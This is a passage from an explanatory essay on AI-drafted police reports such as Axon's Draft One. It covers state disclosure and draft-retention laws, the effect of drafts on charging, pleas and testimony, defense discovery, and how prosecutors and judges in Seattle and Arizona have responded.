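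According to the EFF's review of Axon's manuals, Draft One's log recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgment or changed a setting, but not what the draft contained or how much the officer changed. A supervisor who wanted to study the whole department might have had to open each officer's log separately. Axon also told Frederick's police that a bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the guardrails against submitting unread drafts.

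Axon now advertises a screen that shows the draft, the transcript and the original footage side by side, which makes it easier to check a sentence before signing. This helps with accuracy, but it doesn't preserve the draft. In December 2025, the EFF still described Draft One as erasing its drafts, and it is unclear whether Axon has since changed this for all its customers. California law now prohibits erasing them.

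### What Utah and California require

Utah acted first with *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (SB 180, 2025), which took effect on May 7, 2025. It requires every police agency to have a generative AI policy that covers which tools employees may use and for what tasks, why they must review the output, and the discipline they may face for violations. Any report or other police record written wholly or partly by AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law doesn't require anyone to keep the AI draft, so a defendant can learn that AI helped write a report but not which sentences it wrote.

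California's SB 524 goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*, it took effect on January 1, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025) reproduces the full text.

The law requires an AI-assisted report to name every AI program the officer used and to state prominently, on each page or in the body of the text, that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that he reviewed its contents and that the facts "are true and correct". This is a stricter promise than Axon's standard wording, in which the officer vouches that the report matches his own recollection.

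The agency must then keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so a reader can compare it with the final version and see what the officer changed. But if an officer generates several drafts and picks the one he prefers, the law appears to require the agency to keep only the first.

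Only the signed report, not any draft, counts as the officer's statement, so an officer does not have to answer for a false sentence that he caught and deleted. This also settles the question of authorship in line with the instrumental view, by treating whatever the officer signs as his account.

The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used AI and any video or audio that went into the report. Vendors may not share, sell or otherwise use the information police give them, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. They may, however, access the data to troubleshoot, reduce bias, improve accuracy and refine the system. The law doesn't define "system refinement," which could cover a great deal.

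SB 524 applies to systems that draft narratives from body-camera or car-camera recordings, and to those that turn an officer's dictation into a report. That definition may not cover a general chatbot when an officer types in a few notes and asks for a narrative, much as the immigration agent near Chicago did.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making agencies publish their AI policies and disclose which of a product's safeguards they required, left unused or let officers switch off. The bill's examples of safeguards included minimum amounts of human editing, deliberately inserted errors and limits on the types of crime the product could be used for. These disclosures would have made public the kind of choices Ferguson criticized in Lafayette and Fort Collins. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial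 Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the House killed it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause.

Digital rights advocates had expected many more states to act that year. In the middle of 2026, Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that "at least two" states had laws on AI-written police reports, and named only Utah and California. Resch describes a model statute from the Policing Project at New York University that would require agencies to keep first drafts and tell the prosecutor and the person under investigation about the use of AI.

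Ferguson welcomed California's law as a significant milestone, but he considers disclosure the least a state could do before locking someone up. He wants more states to pass such laws and police departments to follow the practices vendors recommend, but he doubts this will be enough unless courts, legal experts and defense lawyers examine the technology critically. He also reads the law as a sign that California is "embracing AI risk in policing", and he thinks people will probably lose their liberty because of documents that AI largely wrote.

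"Embracing" is a little unfair to the legislators, since California's police were already using Draft One before the law and could have kept using it without labels or stored drafts. But the law does let AI write the first account and has the officer verify it. Neither Utah nor California requires officers to record, before they see the software's draft and in their own words, why they stopped or searched someone, but a state that took the accountability view seriously could add that requirement.

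## What the draft does to charging, plea bargains and testimony

In the hypothetical traffic stop, the draft put the driver's consent before the search, although the recording didn't establish which came first. The officer signed it, and a prosecutor now has a report in which the driver agreed to the search that turned up illegal pills. Ferguson told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2024), that courts use the police report to decide whether the grounds for suspicion justify taking away a person's freedom. How much the error hurts the driver depends on how far his case goes and whether anyone watches the video.

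### From the charge to the sentence

The prosecutor who decides on charges usually starts with the report, and in a minor drug case may read little else. Ferguson worries that the officer's factual and legal account directly shapes that decision, and software has now written much of that account. If the officer had written, "I opened the rear door while he was answering," a careful prosecutor might have played the recording or dropped the case. Nothing in the signed version prompts that check, so the prosecutor charges the driver with possession.

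A judge must normally decide within about two days of an arrest without a warrant whether there is probable cause to hold the person. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the judge can rely on the officer's written account, without witnesses or cross-examination. There is rarely time to compare that account with the video. For this driver, the error hardly matters yet, because the judge is deciding whether he probably had the pills, and the lawfulness of the search comes up later. Other errors, such as the threats that Draft One invented in the Australian test, could put someone in jail at this point.

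A motion to suppress, in which the driver's lawyer asks the judge to exclude the pills, is the best chance to catch the problem. The prosecution must then prove that the driver consented voluntarily, the officer usually testifies, and either side can play the video. Ferguson's worry about timing matters most here, because a few seconds may decide the case. The video may not settle the timing, since a chest-mounted camera could be pointing at the driver while the officer's hand is on the rear door.

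Green describes a similar error. A car's owner refuses a search, a passenger urges him to allow it, and the draft attributes the passenger's consent to the owner. Mistakes can also hurt the prosecution. In another of Green's examples, an officer sees drugs in plain view on top of the glove compartment, but the draft places them inside it, so a court may exclude lawfully found evidence.

The driver will probably never have such a hearing. In an essay republished on FlaglerLive, Ferguson points out that plea bargains resolve more than 95 percent of cases and that most cases are misdemeanors, so "there may never be a chance to check" the report against the scene. Suppose the prosecutor offers the driver probation if he pleads guilty at his next court date. His lawyer has dozens of other clients, and according to the report he consented, so she tells him that a motion to suppress would probably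 fail. He can't remember exactly when the door opened. Fighting the charge would mean more days off work or, if he can't afford bail, more weeks in jail. He takes the offer without anyone having played the twelve seconds of engine noise.

This is why Ferguson worries most about minor cases. Misdemeanor cases have footage too, but watching it may take longer than anyone plans to spend on the case. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, agrees, but adds that an error in a serious case can harm the defendant far more. He quotes Axon executives as saying that most agencies then using Draft One used it for all incidents, despite the default limits.

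Ferguson's argument depends on how often defense lawyers in minor cases recommend a plea without watching the video. The 95 percent plea rate doesn't measure that, because some lawyers do watch the video and recommend a plea because it confirms the report.

After a guilty plea, the judge may use the report to decide how serious the offense was. The usual rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing, so the judge can rely on the text directly. The order of consent and search no longer matters, but a line describing the driver as evasive or aggressive could affect his sentence. Ferguson also lists probation among the decisions that rest on the report. If police arrest the driver again while he is on probation, a judge can send him to jail without a jury trial, on a lower standard of proof and with looser limits on hearsay. Many courts also admit illegally seized evidence at probation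 revocation hearings, so an invented fact in the draft would do more damage there than a search put in the wrong order.

### Testimony based on a draft

If the driver turns down the offer and goes to trial, the jury will probably never see the report. The rules of evidence generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made out of court and offered to prove what it asserts. The federal rules make an exception for government records, but prosecutors can't use it to introduce what police officers observed, and many states have similar limits. Vista Criminal Law, a defense firm, says that officers still read their reports to refresh their memory and that defense lawyers use them to show that an officer's story has changed.

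Suppose the trial takes place ten months after the stop and the officer can't recall the search. The prosecutor hands him the report, he reads it silently and returns it, and he then testifies from his refreshed memory. Lawyers can use almost any document this way, because the evidence is supposed to be the witness's memory, not the document. But this officer never had a clear memory of when he touched the door. He reads that the driver consented and that he "then" opened it, and he sincerely swears to that order. The hearsay rule has kept the report out of evidence, but the jury still hears the model's guess as the officer's sworn testimony.

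Reading an AI draft may change an officer's memory long before the trial. Stanley argues that memory is so malleable that officers should give their own account before they see any video or other evidence. An officer's recollection and the camera's recording are two separate sources, and each can expose gaps in the other. If the officer starts from a summary of the recording, Stanley writes, only one source really remains, and the summary can "reshape and contaminate" the officer's memory. Fan recalls in her Jotwell review that the same concern had policymakers debating only a few years ago whether officers should watch their footage before writing a report. Although a video can mislead through its angle, a draft seems riskier in one respect because it can add events that never happened.

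Green adds that people who hand a mental task to a machine tend to engage less with the material and remember less of it. Both arguments draw on general research about memory and attention, not on experiments with officers reading AI drafts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Writing his own report can also reinforce an officer's mistaken memory, but he has to search his memory before any finished text can influence him.

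The report's other use at trial is to expose contradictions in the officer's testimony, which depends on the officer having written it himself. If he wrote in March that the driver agreed before he opened the door, but testifies in January that he opened it while the driver was answering, the defense lawyer can ask which version is true. If software wrote the March version, the officer can reply that he missed a bad sentence, and a contradiction that might once have suggested a lie now shows carelessness. Testimony that matches the report is also weaker evidence. When the officer wrote the report independently, the match is some evidence that he remembers the event, but when he learned the story from the draft, it may show only that he read the draft.

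The draft also gives the defense ways to challenge the officer. Green expects lawyers to argue that the AI, not the officer, wrote the report, and to question whether the officer can confirm its details from first-hand knowledge. According to Resch, Ferguson suggests asking what source material the officer consulted, how long he spent comparing the draft with the recording, and which discrepancies he found. Resch would also ask which passages he changed and why. An officer who can't answer may look less credible than one who wrote a poor report.

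Defenders of AI drafting can answer much of this by pointing out that the officer signs the report, adopting it as his own, and is cross-examined on the stand. The recording also remains available to anyone who doubts him. The rules of evidence support this. When a witness can no longer remember an event, the federal rules may allow a lawyer to read aloud a record that the witness "made or adopted" while the event was fresh in his mind, provided it accurately reflects what he knew. Witnesses have also long signed statements that detectives or lawyers typed for them. Kevin Metcalf, a former federal agent and prosecutor, criticizes AI-written reports in HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness*, but he agrees that the person whose name is on the report must defend it, since AI "will never take the stand".

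Adoption is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for an AI-assisted report, but it does less to solve the problem in the traffic stop, because the officer still doesn't know what happened after he signs a sentence about it. Cross-examination might reveal that he doesn't know when he opened the door, but only if the case gets that far.

Stanley also argues that defendants' Sixth Amendment right to confront their accusers requires that they be able to examine how the software produced the evidence. This argument has limited support in current law. A defendant can confront the officer who testifies, and several federal appeals courts have held that raw machine output is not a witness's statement. An LLM's narrative is very different from a radar reading, though, so those decisions may not apply if a prosecutor ever offers the draft itself as evidence.

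### What the defense can ask for

Resch draws on Ferguson's article for a list of requests to make in discovery, the process by which the defense obtains evidence held by the prosecution. The list includes the model's name and version, its instructions and "creativity" setting, and the crime type and charge level the officer selected. He would also ask for every draft and edit, any automatic word substitutions, the access logs, the officer's feedback on errors, and the vendor's contract with the department.

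The driver's lawyer needs only a few of these. If the first draft contained the word "then" and the officer left it alone, the order of events came from the software. If he added the word himself, she can question him about it as his own claim. The log would show when he requested the draft and when he signed the acknowledgment. If only ninety seconds passed between the two, it would be hard to believe that he carefully compared the draft with the video. The model's instructions matter less in a single case, but they could affect thousands of cases. Stanley imagines a hidden instruction to tell the story so that the officer doesn't appear to violate the Constitution. He has no evidence that Axon uses one, but he argues that outsiders couldn't find out if it did.

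The main constitutional argument for these requests rests on *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that due process requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favorable to the accused if it is material to guilt or punishment. Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness and to evidence that only the police have. An unedited first draft could qualify, because it might show that the officer never supplied the fact that justified the search. The company's model and instructions are harder to obtain. Green notes that vendors treat much of this information as proprietary, so police and prosecutors may not have it to disclose. Stanley foresees courts dismissing charges over inadequate disclosure, defendants challenging old convictions, and lawyers calling OpenAI's computer scientists to testify about how they trained the model.

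If the department no longer has the draft, Resch urges defense lawyers to ask the court to exclude the report, tell the jury it may assume the missing material was unfavorable, or even dismiss the case. He argues that courts should presume a report unreliable when the police can't produce its drafts and logs. That presumption would go well beyond federal constitutional law. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Axon has admitted that it chose not to store drafts, partly to spare its customers disclosure problems. The admission helps the defense, but it is evidence of the vendor's motives, not the officer's. A judge may also find that the defendant can make the same argument from the surviving recording without the draft. State law can give defendants more protection, and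 where it requires agencies to keep drafts, as California's does, a missing draft is much harder to excuse.

Resch also proposes hearings on whether AI-generated evidence meets the reliability standards for expert testimony, because the same input can produce different text each time. Such hearings would make sense if a prosecutor offered the AI's narrative as proof, but they are a poor fit when the officer testifies from memory and the report is not in evidence.

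These rights are weakest in cases that end in guilty pleas, the ones that worry Ferguson most. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence (material that undermines a witness) before a defendant pleads guilty. Some states require earlier disclosure, but in those that don't, the driver could plead guilty before his lawyer had any right to see the first draft.

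### How prosecutors have responded

On September 25, 2024, Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle, told local police that the office would not accept narratives written with AI. Green calls the office the first in the country to publicly announce such a refusal. GeekWire obtained Clark's memo through a public records request. Clark described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Resch identifies the software as Draft One.

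Clark worried about officers as well as defendants. In a passage quoted by EFF (2024), he noted that officers must vouch for the narrative under penalty of perjury, yet some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review". An officer who testifies that such a report is accurate will be wrong, and may be unable to show that he was mistaken rather than lying. The office could then put him on its Brady list of officers whose testimony it may not be able to rely on, which could damage every later case that depends on his word. The memo left open the possibility of accepting AI-assisted reports once the technology improves.

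Mary Moriarty, the chief prosecutor in Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, took a less formal approach. She told Green that her office had raised its concerns with police, who assured it they would not use AI to write reports. Both approaches depend on officers' honesty, because a prosecutor can't easily recognize an unlabeled AI-assisted report. In September 2026, the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, warned police to "be cautious", in the words of *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

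### What judges have done

Judge Ellis criticized the immigration agent near Chicago in November 2025, in two sentences of a footnote, according to Fortune (2025). WTTW News quoted her as writing that, to the extent agents used ChatGPT for use-of-force reports, this "further undermines their credibility". She already had body-camera footage that contradicted the reports, and she treated the use of AI as another reason to doubt them, not as grounds for excluding them. A judge with only the report would have had no footage to check it against.

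A year later, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner who decides preliminary matters in Maricopa County Superior Court in Phoenix, Arizona, went further. He released a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving on October 29, 2026. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported a speed of 100 miles per hour, a smell of alcohol, several open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. Those facts would ordinarily be more than enough for probable cause, but the trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo's AI had helped generate it. Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, in whole or in part, so he could not find probable cause.

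The disclosure also included an assurance that all the facts came "solely" from the officer's account (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). Fenzel evidently did not find that sufficient. Raul Garcia, who represents the state police, responded with the adoption argument, saying that the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against body-camera footage before submitting it.

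Fenzel identified a real gap in the record, but releasing the man seems a poor way to deal with it. A short sworn statement from the trooper about what he personally saw and smelled could have settled the matter. Fenzel left the prosecution free to continue, but the man missed a court date on November 12. The decision also gives troopers a reason to leave out the disclosure, since a trooper who did so would probably have got a finding of probable cause.

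Fenzel's next decision concerned Draft One. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reported that police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested a woman on November 12 after a domestic disturbance. Relatives alleged that she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. The officer disclosed that Draft One had generated the report and affirmed having reviewed and edited it.

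Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, on ordinary legal grounds, because he saw too little evidence that the alleged victim reasonably feared immediate injury. According to the narrative, the woman made no specific threats and did not move toward the alleged victim. In this case, at least, the AI-assisted report kept facts that helped the suspect, the opposite of the legal gap-filling Ferguson fears. Fenzel did find probable cause for two misdemeanors, disorderly conduct and criminal damage, but wrote that the evidence had limited weight because he knew so little about the AI's contribution.

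A commissioner who distrusted a Draft One report therefore still found it enough to support charges. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only the low standard that applies just after an arrest. The commissioner didn't decide whether a defendant is entitled to the first draft or whether a court should exclude a report when the draft is missing.

Maricopa County's prosecutors have tried to meet Fenzel's objection by improving the wording of AI disclosures. Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that they had emailed police agencies about these disclosures. According to Focal News, the office acknowledged in the November 10 email that it didn't yet know what judges expected. It offered a template stating that the officer had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity,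 and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

That would be misleading for Draft One, which writes the whole first narrative, though it may be true of an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up his own paragraphs. In the hypothetical traffic stop, the officer could sign the template in good faith and the judge would not know that the software had chosen the word "then".
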